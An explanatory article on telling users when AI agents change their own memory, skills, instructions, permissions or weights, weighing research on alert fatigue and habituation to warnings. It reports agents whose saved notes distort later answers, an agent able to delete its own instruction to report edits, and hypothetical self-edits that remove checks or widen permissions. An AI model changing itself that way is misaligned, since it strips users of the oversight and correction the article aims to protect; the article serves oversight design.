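# Telling users when an AI agent changes itself, without causing alert fatigue

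## How agents change themselves, and why telling users is hard

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a command line, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Many agents also change themselves while they work. They save notes about the user, rewrite their own standing instructions, add skills and schedule jobs, and any of these changes can alter what the agent does later. Designers have to decide which changes to tell users about, when, and in what form.

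A wrong note can stay in use for a long time. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) recalls running a mock stock portfolio with an AI assistant and making clear it was just for fun. Almost six months later, while planning real investments, Grush asked a related question. The assistant brought up one of the pretend holdings as if it were real and reported how much its value had risen.

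Grush could spot that error because people generally know which shares they own. A wrong note about what someone prefers is harder to catch. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent writes in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent still tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

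The case comes from a benchmark of 1,600 tasks that Mao and colleagues ran on sixteen models in two agent frameworks. In each task, the user makes a claim in a first chat, and a second chat starts in a fresh session, so the claim can carry over only through the agent's own notes. When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. The team did not randomly assign which runs saved the claim, so part of the gap may come from claims that models find persuasive anyway. But the gap appeared in all 32 pairings of model and framework, and when the team firmly told one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs that had saved nothing. Newer models do better. In one framework, the failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and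 15% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, though the rate for the later generations was still more than twice as high when they had saved a note.

### Self-modifications and ordinary actions

A self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to anything that shapes its later behaviour: its memory, instructions, skills, schedules, permissions or weights (the numerical parameters of the underlying model). Some of these changes are much riskier than others, but all of them differ from an ordinary action such as deleting a file.

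*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, makes the difference exact by writing the agent as A = (Θ, M, T, W), where Θ is the model's parameters, M is memory, T is tools and skills, and W is workflow rules. Files, messages and web pages outside the agent belong to the environment, E. In each round the agent observes E, acts, receives feedback, and generates candidate updates to itself. It then selects one or none of them to commit. Deleting a file changes E, while saving a note changes A, so the next round starts with a slightly different agent.

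An observer can't always tell whether an agent is changing itself or just doing its task. OpenClaw, one of the two frameworks that Mao and colleagues tested, keeps its memory as ordinary text files in the user's workspace, so writing a file there may be either. It counts as a self-change if the agent will later load the file as guidance.

A saved note is much harder for a user to judge than an action such as deleting a file. Someone who approves a deletion knows roughly what will happen, but a note may sit unused for months and then affect an answer in a conversation that nobody had in mind when the agent wrote it. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for it to influence a later decision. The Sentimental Archiving note illustrates the difference. It was a fair record of what the user liked, and a user who inspected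 it the day it was saved would probably have seen nothing wrong with it, but it caused trouble when the agent applied it to a client.

Changes of this kind are routine, and users ask for very few of them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. They searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember" or "store" and found an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries. A keyword search can miss requests worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64%, across 7,051 memory updates. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it did so at about one turn in eleven.

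Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. This is only partly reassuring, because the Sentimental Archiving note was also based on the user's words.

### Informing, asking and keeping a record

A message about a change can serve one of three purposes. A notice informs the user without stopping the agent. The user only has to glance at it and decide whether to look further, and the change takes effect even if they miss it.

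An approval request holds a change back until the user accepts or rejects it, so it interrupts the user, stops the agent and requires a judgement. That judgement is harder than an "Allow" button makes it seem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users are pursuing their own goal while overseeing the agent. To approve a step properly, they have to assess it as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces are not built to support this work.

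The remaining option is to keep a record without notifying the user. ChatGPT's list of saved memories, which users can open from the settings menu, is one example, and Grush recommends going through it entry by entry. A record doesn't interrupt users when the agent changes, but they have to remember later that it exists and review all the changes at once. By then, the agent may have acted on a bad entry many times.

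### Why more messages can mean less oversight

A hypothetical office assistant manages one person's mail, calendar and documents. It makes 400 changes to itself a month, and 4 of them are harmful, so the base rate (the share of all changes that are harmful) is 1%. If the assistant sends a message about every change, 396 of the 400 messages are false alarms, meaning they report harmless changes. The user receives about twenty messages every working day, and roughly one a week reports a harmful change.

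Habituation will weaken the user's response to messages as they are repeated, even if the messages are useful. Alert fatigue also depends on content, because it is the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many alerts, most of them unimportant. Even a message that the user reads can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. This bias applies when an assistant proposes to remember something, because the proposal is in effect a recommendation.

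If the assistant stays silent, all 4 harmful changes stay in place, because users cannot oversee changes they don't know about. But reporting every change teaches users to ignore the messages, and the 4 that matter look like the other 396.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates why telling users is hard, though its example concerns an agent's actions rather than its self-modifications. It compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's proposed actions a person must review. Guard A asks its reviewer five times, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. Guard B asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit, so a malicious action gets through. Guard B requires more reviews but is less safe, so the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. The example assumes that reviewers tire, and only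 measurements of real people can show how quickly and how far their attention drops.

Researchers and companies now recognize that frequent approval requests can weaken human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for repeated requests making review reflexive, which can go on long before any particular failure reveals it. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to mean that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, conceded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that manual review can become habitual, since users approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Anthropic was describing a weakness in its own safeguard, but it also had a reason to stress the point, because it was explaining why it wanted an automatic reviewer to take over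 most of that work.

Mitchell and colleagues go further than most, arguing that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight needs, because the overseer practises the task less and loses track of what is going on. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research but reports no new experiment. They consider the objection that people will adapt, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. The first point seems right for approval requests, but it is weaker for plain notices, where the user authorises nothing and the more likely failure is that nobody reads them.

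### Direct evidence and borrowed evidence

Very little research directly tests how to tell users about an agent's changes to itself. Such studies would have people use an agent for a while, receive messages about its changes, and either catch or miss the harmful ones. Mao and colleagues measured what models do with their notes, and Dash and colleagues studied logs of what ChatGPT had saved. Work like this shows that agents change themselves often and that some of the changes do damage, but not whether a notice would have helped. Evidence about repairs is also scarce. Chen and colleagues found little on how to undo the further changes that result from a bad one.

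Most of the research a designer can use comes from related areas: computer security warnings, permission prompts, the alerts that clinical software shows to doctors, and people approving agents' actions. The last is the closest match, though it concerns actions rather than changes an agent makes to itself. In general, people respond less to alerts as they are repeated, and false alarms make this worse. That pattern very probably carries over, since all these settings rely on the same human attention. Specific numbers from this research are less safe to apply to self-changes.

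A security warning usually concerns an outside threat, such as a suspicious website or an attachment from a stranger. A notice of self-modification concerns an assistant the user chose and relies on, often acting on something the user said. That could make people more trusting than the warning studies suggest. It could also make them more curious, since people find a note about themselves more interesting than one about a security certificate. Nobody has good data on which effect is stronger.

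The other reason is that a self-modification may have no visible effect when the user hears of it, and sometimes none afterwards. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a one-line instruction in a memory file that told a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. For months the instruction filtered out useful preprints without producing an error, and Illingworth began to suspect it only because colleagues kept emailing papers that the tool should have found. Illingworth had written the rule, so this was not a self-modification, but a line that an agent writes for itself would be just as hard to notice.

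An experiment supports this. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) built a benchmark of 100 everyday decisions about topics such as health, money and safety, each with two or three points the user needed to hear. Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. The share of answers that left out at least one of those points rose for all five models, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Brevity alone did not force the omissions, since Gemini kept the safety warning about distance in a 23-word answer about where to put a generator.

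In another condition, the models wrote the note themselves. During a chat about something unrelated, such as a dinner menu, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. GPT-6 Luna recorded this as a general trait: "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". Critical omissions on other topics then rose by 5 to 14 percentage points for four of the five models. This result is weaker than the one for the stated preference, because some of the rise came from simply having had an earlier chat. When Cahyono used the same chat without the remark as the baseline, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

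A user who saw "prefers short, simple answers" in a notice would have good reason to accept it, because it is true, they said it themselves, and it sounds considerate. Someone who clicks through a warning about a malicious website may later discover the mistake, but a user who accepts this note may never learn what the answers left out, and so may never find a reason to start reading the notices again.

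## Listing an agent's changes and rating each one

To decide which changes to announce, a designer first needs a list of what the agent can change about itself. The list should be organized by where the agent writes each change, because the same words can have very different effects in different places. Chen and colleagues give the example "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page, this is only a stranger's claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, and in a skill it becomes a rule for making decisions. In a template that the agent fills in when it calls a tool, it can affect what the agent buys or books.

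### What agents change

Memory entries are notes about the user or the work. Claude Code, for example, saves the user's role and preferences, corrections, facts about ongoing projects, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation, and opens the fuller notes only when it needs them. All of these files are plain text that users can read, edit or delete.

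ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers. For example, it changes a trip planned for July to a trip taken in July once the date has passed. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users see a summary of these memories that may leave out details.

Standing instructions and character files hold project rules or describe how the agent should behave. OpenClaw keeps its agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md and adds it to normal sessions, so the file "carries real weight", according to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that Hermes Agent reads a similar file when a session starts, so an edit made partway through has no effect until the next session. A user who watches for odd behaviour right after the edit will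 see none. But changes to these files are the easiest to inspect, because a person can compare the old and new text line by line.

Skills are written procedures, sometimes with scripts and reference files attached. In Hermes Agent, a skill file covers when to use the skill, the steps, known pitfalls and how to check the result. The agent sees only a skill's name and short description until a task calls for it, so a bad edit can sit unused for weeks. Reading skills one at a time may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite research in which several installed skills, each incomplete, together reconstructed a harmful workflow.

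A tool connection gives the agent access to an outside service, such as a mail account or a database. It also brings text from that service into the agent's context, and the agent may save some of that text as a new memory. Chen and colleagues therefore count installing a connector among "safety-bearing writes". A schedule makes the agent act at set times without a request. A person can read the list of connections and scheduled jobs, but what a job does may depend on files that change later. In Hermes Agent, a scheduled job runs without prompting the user to trust the skills in a project folder. If the user has already trusted that folder, the job loads whatever skills are there now, except any that a security scanner rates as dangerous.

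Permission settings determine what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code program enforces these settings whatever the model attempts, whereas Claude tries to follow its instruction files but may not always do so. Changing a permission therefore moves a limit that the model could not otherwise cross. The change takes effect the next time the agent attempts the action. The setting may be a single readable line, but it doesn't list everything the agent could now do.

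Weights change when an agent fine-tunes its own model or loads an adapter, a small add-on set of parameters. The change takes effect once the agent runs on the new parameters. People can't read this change as text, so they can only test the agent's behaviour before and after. Chen and colleagues found less evidence about weight changes than about changes to memory or skills.

The list should also include the controls on the agent, such as approval rules, logs and notice settings. Chen and colleagues note that later decisions depend on these records too, so an outdated approval rule can itself become a risk. Claude Code protects one such control. A session started by another session can turn automatic memory off, but a person has to start a session directly to turn it back on.

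### How current products announce changes

Claude Code shows messages such as "Saved 2 memories" while it works. The message gives the number of notes but not their content, so a user has to open the memory folder to read them. A note that gets the user's job wrong and a note about a harmless formatting preference would produce the same message.

According to OpenAI's help page, a "Sources" list may appear below a ChatGPT answer that drew on memory, showing the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed. The page describes no message when ChatGPT saves something. Showing sources with the answer lets the user see a note next to an answer it affected and judge whether it belonged there. It also suits a memory that a background process keeps revising, where a notice of every revision would be nearly useless. But the user learns of a bad note only after ChatGPT has used it, and OpenAI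 says the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

By default, Hermes Agent creates, edits and deletes its own skills without approval, including during a background review after it has replied. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes an optional setting that holds each change in a pending list with a one-line summary. The user can open a full comparison of the old and new text, then approve or reject changes one by one or all at once. Messaging apps cut the comparison short, so someone approving changes from a phone may not see everything they accept. Memory has the same optional setting, and Nous Research tells users to check the pending list when an expected memory is missing, which suggests that pending changes are easy to forget.

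OpenClaw relies on the agent to report its own changes. Its *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to revise its character file and includes the line "If you change this file, tell the user". This notice depends on the model following that line, which the agent could delete when it edits the file, leaving no instruction there to report the deletion.

Product designers have focused more on letting users inspect an agent than on telling them when it changes. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 publicly available agentic systems for interface features that regulators could require. Their six patterns include memory that users can inspect and edit, and rules that users set for when an agent must ask them. None of the six is a notice that the agent has changed itself, although a visible trace of the agent's steps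 could include one. Feng and colleagues also want regulators to stop developers from hiding memory controls deep in settings, which matters most in products that rely on users to check for changes themselves.

### A score for each layer of the agent

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares kinds of change by dividing an agent into five layers: pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities; post-training alignment, which shapes its default behaviour; self-narrative, meaning character files and other self-descriptions; memory; and weight changes made while the agent is in use. Tallam argues that people can most easily inspect the layers that matter least. A reviewer can read and restore a character file in minutes, but nobody can read a change to the weights, even though it alters how the model interprets every instruction.

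Tallam turns this into a score for each layer:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here g is the layer's governance load, roughly how hard the layer is to keep under control. The symbol μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily people can observe the layer. All four range from 0 to 1. The constant ε, which Tallam sets at 0.05, keeps the score from growing without limit when o is close to zero.

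| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the top of the fraction is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.364, and dividing by 0.60 gives 0.61. For weights, 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.18, and dividing by 0.20 gives 0.90. For self-description, 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, and dividing by 1.05 gives 0.02. Self-description changes most often but gets by far the lowest score, because it is easy to see and restore.

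Tallam makes clear that these inputs are illustrative guesses, and the ranking depends heavily on them. If the observability of weights were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the score for weights would fall to 0.60, just below memory's. The score for self-description is even less secure. Its reversibility of 0.95 fits the file, which anyone can restore, but not the agent's behaviour, because much of the changed behaviour in Tallam's experiment persisted after the file was restored. With memory's reversibility of 0.35, self-description would score 0.31. Tallam also compares a self-description that loads into every interaction to a constitution, which is hard to reconcile with a coupling of only 0.50. With that lower reversibility and a coupling of 1.00, self-description would score 0.62, slightly above memory.

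Even with better measurements, the framework would leave out some of the changes that a designer most needs to catch. It has no layer for permissions, tool connections, schedules or the notice system itself. A designer could add a layer for permissions, but the formula would give it a very low score because permissions rarely change. With μ at 0.01, c and o at 1.00, and no way to reverse the change, the score is about 0.01, half that of self-description.

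Counting frequency makes sense for estimating the total burden of governing an agent, which is Tallam's purpose, but less sense for deciding whether to tell a user about one change. The score also applies to a whole layer, so a note about a user's favourite font gets the same 0.61 as a note that misstates their medical history.

### Five questions about a single change

A more useful rating sheet would apply to individual changes and leave out how often they happen. Chen and colleagues compare the places where agents store things by persistence, scope, reversibility, observability and authority. Each of these can become a question:

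1. How long does the change last? It may end with the session, expire on a set date or stay until someone removes it. Claude Code eventually deletes old session transcripts but keeps its memory files until the user or Claude removes them.
2. How many tasks does it touch? A line in a file that loads at every start can affect everything the agent does, while a skill for filing expenses affects only expenses.
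3. Can someone undo it? The answer has to cover the consequences as well as the text. Chen and colleagues note that isolating a bad memory does nothing about a skill that the agent has already built from it.
4. Is its effect visible? The question is whether a user would notice in normal use that something had gone wrong. This differs from asking whether the text is readable. The note about short answers in Cahyono's experiment was perfectly readable, but the harm it did was hard to notice.
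5. Does it widen the agent's authority or weaken oversight? This covers new permissions and connections, and also any change that removes a check, hides a log entry or stops a notice.

The answers should stay separate. If a reviewer added them up, four reassuring answers could hide a "yes" to the last question.

### Rating the office assistant's changes

The hypothetical office assistant makes 400 changes to itself a month: 320 memory entries, 50 skill edits, 20 edits to standing instructions, 8 new connections or schedules, and 2 permission changes. It doesn't change its weights. The table rates one invented change of each kind.

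| Change | How long it lasts | Tasks it touches | Can someone undo it? | Is the effect visible? | More authority or less oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry: "Prefers meetings after 10 a.m." | Until removed | Scheduling | Yes, easily | Yes, in the calendar | No |
| Skill edit: use last month's exchange rate if today's is missing | Until removed | Expense claims | The text, yes; submitted claims need correcting | Barely, because the totals look plausible | No |
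| Instruction edit: "Answer routine mail without checking first" | Until removed | All mail | The text, yes; sent mail, no | Only in the sent folder | Yes, it removes a check |
| New schedule: archive newsletters every evening | Until cancelled | All incoming mail | Mostly | Barely, because missing mail is hard to notice | Yes, the assistant acts without a request |
| Permission change: share documents outside the company without asking | Until revoked | Any document | The setting, yes; the disclosure, no | Not until an outsider mentions it | Yes |

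All five changes last until someone removes them, so the first question doesn't distinguish between them. It would if the assistant gave some of its changes an expiry date, which would also limit the damage from a bad change.

The kind of change is only a rough guide to how much it matters. The assistant could save "The user doesn't want to be asked about routine mail" as a memory entry, which could have the same effect as the instruction edit but be much harder to find among 320 entries. If harm were spread evenly, about three of the four harmful changes would be memory entries, because there are so many of them. Harm may well be concentrated in the rarer and more powerful kinds of change, but a designer who watched only connections and permissions would be relying on that assumption.

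Nobody will fill in 400 rating sheets a month, so the designer can rate each kind of change in advance. An automatic reviewer (a model or set of rules that judges a change before any person sees it) can then look for individual changes that aren't typical of their kind. The fifth question needs the most care here, because a few words in an ordinary note can remove a check.

### Different write paths for different changes

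An agent's code can also restrict how it makes each kind of change. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign trade assistant whose open-source version does this. The assistant can change only the user's profile, long-term memory and skills, each through its own write path. It cannot change its weights, its tool code or the logic that assembles its context.

The assistant updates the profile directly only with information the user has explicitly given. If it infers something from a pattern across several conversations, it suggests the update and waits for the user to confirm it. A memory tool writes entries to long-term memory when the user asks, and a separate reviewing agent can add more after a session without confirmation.

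Changes to skills are the most tightly controlled, because the agent can read skills and propose changes but cannot write them. The server checks and stores each proposal, and the user sees every file the proposal would write. When the user confirms, the system applies the stored copy, so the agent can't substitute something else between review and approval. The system refuses an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, and it keeps one earlier version so the user can undo the change. Proposals expire, and each user can have only a limited number of them.

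In the first open-source release, only the user interface required confirmation of a new skill. The current version enforces this on the server and gives the agent no tool for writing skills, so the safeguard no longer depends on the interface or on the model following instructions. OpenClaw asks the agent to report its own edits but has no similar way to enforce this. Zhang and colleagues report that the proposal system passes all 55 of its software tests. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how well users judge the proposals.

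The extra care for skills is justified because a skill in EvoAgent can name plugins, which become available to the agent when the skill loads, so editing a skill's text can change which tools the agent has. But the system decides how to handle a change based on where it will be stored, not what it does. A corrected typo in a skill has to wait for the user, while a memory entry about answering routine mail without checking could be added without confirmation.

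## Why people stop noticing repeated messages

Whichever changes a designer announces, users will see the same kind of message many times and become habituated to it without deciding to ignore it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain habituation with a theory from the psychology of learning. When someone first sees a message, the brain forms a model of it. The next time a similar message appears, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with that model. If the two match, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking properly at the message. If they differ enough, the response returns, which is called sensitization. The model becomes more stable with repeated matches and weakens through forgetting when the person hasn't seen the message for a while.

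Claude Code's message "Saved 2 memories" is close to a worst case. Only the number changes, so users can soon predict nearly all of it.

Habituation is a decline in attention to something a person encounters repeatedly. It differs from a habit, which is a learned response to a cue, such as clicking "Allow" whenever a dialog appears. Habituation happens earlier, when the dialog should catch the person's attention. Vance and colleagues note that it occurs in organisms from single-celled protozoa to humans and saves energy for things that matter to survival. Because it is involuntary, telling users to read notices more carefully is unlikely to prevent it.

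### What brain scans can and cannot show

Visual habituation appears in the brain as repetition suppression, a drop in neural activity when a person sees the same thing again. Researchers can observe it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI to track how people habituate to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further with later ones. This suggests that if the hypothetical office assistant reported every change, its user's attention would begin to drop with the second message on the first morning.

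In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) compared how brain responses to security warnings and ordinary software screenshots change with repetition. They scanned 22 people aged 20 to 27 who viewed 20 warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots six times each, mixed with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. In most of the brain regions that responded to repetition, activity fell steadily and was still falling at the sixth viewing. General tiredness doesn't explain the decline, because the one-time screenshots drew a stronger response than the final showing of the repeated images in almost every region.

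The warnings produced more activity than the screenshots in a few brain regions, including the right anterior insula, which other research associates with expecting something bad. But in those regions, the response to both kinds of image fell at a similar rate. A message about a dangerous permission may therefore get more attention at first than a message about a font, but that attention may fade in much the same way. The study was small and could have missed a modest difference, and in part of the visual system the response to warnings fell more slowly. The participants also knew that the warnings were mock images with no bearing on their own computers. Real danger might hold attention for longer, but a designer shouldn't rely on a message's seriousness alone to keep people noticing it.

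Researchers still disagree about what causes repetition suppression. One explanation is that neurons that have just responded need time to recover. Another is that the brain responds less to what it expects. Kirwan and colleagues cite experiments in which suppression depended on how often people expected an image to repeat. Vance and colleagues think both mechanisms probably contribute. If expectation matters, users' attention to a notice may depend on how predictable it is as well as how often it appears.

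Brain scans are also a poor guide to decisions. Lower activity doesn't show whether someone understood a warning or was about to choose badly, since a person can recognize a familiar warning at a glance and still do the safe thing. Kirwan and colleagues found rising activity in brain regions associated with mind wandering and inferred that attention was drifting, but participants responded on more than 94% of trials throughout. They were also lying still in a noisy machine and looking at a new image every few seconds, unlike people using an assistant at work.

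### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on a phone

Most studies of habituation to warnings last a single session, but an agent's user may receive notices for months. Vance and colleagues therefore ran two longer experiments for their 2018 paper. In the first, 15 people came in for a scan at the same time on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, among 100 images of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed between viewings.

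An eye tracker in the scanner counted fixations, or times the eyes rested on one spot. On the first day, participants averaged 9.1 fixations on a warning during its three seconds on screen. By the fifth day the average had fallen by about a fifth, to 7.35. Attention partly recovered overnight. The first viewing of a warning each day drew about 0.4 more fixations than the last viewing the day before, too few to offset the decline. The scans also showed recovery at the start of days two to four, but no significant recovery on day five.

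*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) had reported this experiment a year earlier and concluded that single-session studies are valid substitutes for longer ones. That makes the short studies more useful to a designer, though a working week is still much shorter than the time an office assistant stays in use.

The second experiment measured behavior. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told student participants that it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, participants had to choose three of ten apps, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone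 at any time, and selling browsing data.

The instructions told participants never to install an app that asked for any of those four, and everyone had to pass a quiz on them before starting. Participants also read that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The analysis covers the 102 people who remained after 32 dropped out. They saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day, about 37% of which included a risky permission.

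At the start, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the third week, that figure had fallen to 55% among the 55 people whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among the 47 whose warnings kept changing appearance. Forgetting which permissions were risky is unlikely to explain the drop, because in a survey afterwards participants rated their concern about those permissions at 6 out of 7 on average.

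In the fixed design, each warning a participant had already seen lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by only about 3%, but the effect accumulated because a typical participant saw about 70 warnings over three weeks. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal. The evidence for this recovery is weak, though, because the result is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

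Participants who installed a risky app came to no harm, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, but refusals declined much less in the group with changing warnings. That is a good argument that appearance matters, but it doesn't show how much of the decline in either group was habituation and how much was a reasonable loss of belief in the warnings.

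The difference between not noticing a warning and not believing it matters for an agent's notices, because a new design can win back a user's attention but can't make an empty warning believable. The office assistant's user would have much more reason to stop believing than the students in the experiment did. More than one in three of the experiment's warnings concerned a real breach of the rules, compared with one in a hundred of the assistant's messages, and the assistant's user would see about four times as many messages a day. The experiment's permission warnings also required a click before anything happened, while a plain notice requires nothing. These differences suggest that attention to the assistant's notices would fall faster than it did in the experiment. However, the students were doing an assigned task for credit, and someone might take more care over an assistant that handles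 their own mail.

### Messages that change their appearance

Polymorphic warnings change their appearance, which is meant to keep the brain's model from matching. In the scanner experiment, Vance and colleagues varied the warnings by adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, or making it zoom in. For the phone experiment, they made 16 versions of the permission warning, half of them animated. The app store showed one of four versions at random and replaced the set every four days.

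Changing the warnings' appearance slowed habituation but did not stop it. After three weeks, people with changing warnings refused 21 percentage points more of the risky apps than people with fixed ones, a large gain for a cosmetic change, but their own refusals had still fallen by 11 points. Eye tracking showed a more modest effect. By the paper's estimates, fixations on changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than on fixed ones within a day, and about a fifth more slowly over the week. Attention to changing warnings also recovered no better overnight, although the theory had predicted that it would.

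The longest trial in these studies lasted three weeks, and its timing favored the design. The 16 versions were divided into sets of four, with a new set every four days, so they would last 16 weekdays. The experiment ran for 15 weekdays and ended just before the new versions would have run out.

The theory suggests that novelty will eventually wear off. The dialog's position, buttons and most of its wording stay the same, and users could come to expect the colours to vary. Going back to an old version may not help much either. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which a new warning design made people more alert, but their habituation returned when they saw the old design again.

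Changing designs could also make an interface confusing. Every participant who received changing warnings noticed the changes, and they still refused more risky apps than the other group did. But a high refusal rate doesn't show whether people found the jiggling tiresome, or whether they would have kept an app that behaved this way without being paid. Changing designs also create a security risk, because users who have never learned what a genuine approval request looks like will find it harder to spot a fake one. And if a red background appears at random, it can't also signal that a change is serious.

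For the office assistant, varying the design of all 400 messages a month would mostly draw attention to the 396 about harmless changes. It makes more sense to vary only the few that a user must see, which would also make a small set of designs last much longer.

Apart from the Kim and Wogalter experiment, all the work on changing designs described here comes from one overlapping group of researchers, who also ran the brain-scan studies. Their results agree across scans, eye tracking and behaviour, which is reassuring, but a study by an independent team would add more than another scan.

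### Noticing that the words have changed

A user may look at a message and still miss the part that matters. Many approval requests use a fixed template with one field that varies, such as the text of the note an agent would save. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs with this structure.

In an experiment on habituation, researchers asked online workers to answer "Yes" to as many pop-up dialogs as they could in a limited time. At first, one field in the dialog held information irrelevant to the task. Then the text in that field changed to an instruction to choose "No", which would let the workers finish the tedious job early. Only 14% noticed the change immediately, according to a review of earlier research in Vance and colleagues. The others kept clicking "Yes", even though they had good reason to want the new information.

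Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tried several ways of drawing attention to the field. Some only changed its colour or contrast. Others blocked the risky button until the user had waited or done something, such as moving the pointer across the text or typing it out. With the best of the blocking designs, people were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared. Designs that changed only colour or contrast did no better than an ordinary dialog.

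Polymorphic warnings were successful, and some of them also used colour. That last result probably differs because a highlight that appears every time becomes part of what people expect to see. If an agent always shows the text of a new memory in bold, users can habituate to the bold text as well as the rest of the message.

All the workers in the 2013 experiment had seen many dialogs before the change, so the experiment could compare designs but couldn't measure the effect of habituation itself. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) measured that effect by introducing the change after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds of answering them. With no special design, heavier exposure cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Two designs remained effective however many dialogs people had seen, and both forced the user to interact with the field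 that changed.

Those two designs, the pointer movement and the retyping, demand different amounts of work. Retyping slowed people down considerably, and they got no faster with practice, so the researchers recommended the pointer movement. Either design can suit an approval request, which stops the agent anyway, but not a plain notice, which would become an interruption if users had to swipe or retype.

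These experiments paid people to click quickly through dialogs where nothing was at stake, so they probably read less than they normally would. In *Replication* (2019), a study with 1,236 participants, Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of the work and then added a financial incentive. People earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a harmless warning, but lost their accumulated bonus if they clicked through a genuine one. The researchers paid everyone the full amount afterwards. People still became habituated, but they made significantly fewer mistakes when they had money to lose, and larger bonuses had more effect. A first loss also briefly made people more careful.

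Users of an agent will seldom get that kind of correction. The participants lost their bonus at the moment of the mistake, so they could connect the two, but accepting a note such as "prefers short, simple answers" has no such visible penalty. Answering the dialogs was also the participants' main job, whereas an office assistant's user is trying to get other work done. The benefit that Busse and colleagues found is therefore likely to shrink for self-modifications, except where a bad change quickly causes an obvious problem, such as a meeting at the wrong time.

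### How routine notices affect serious ones

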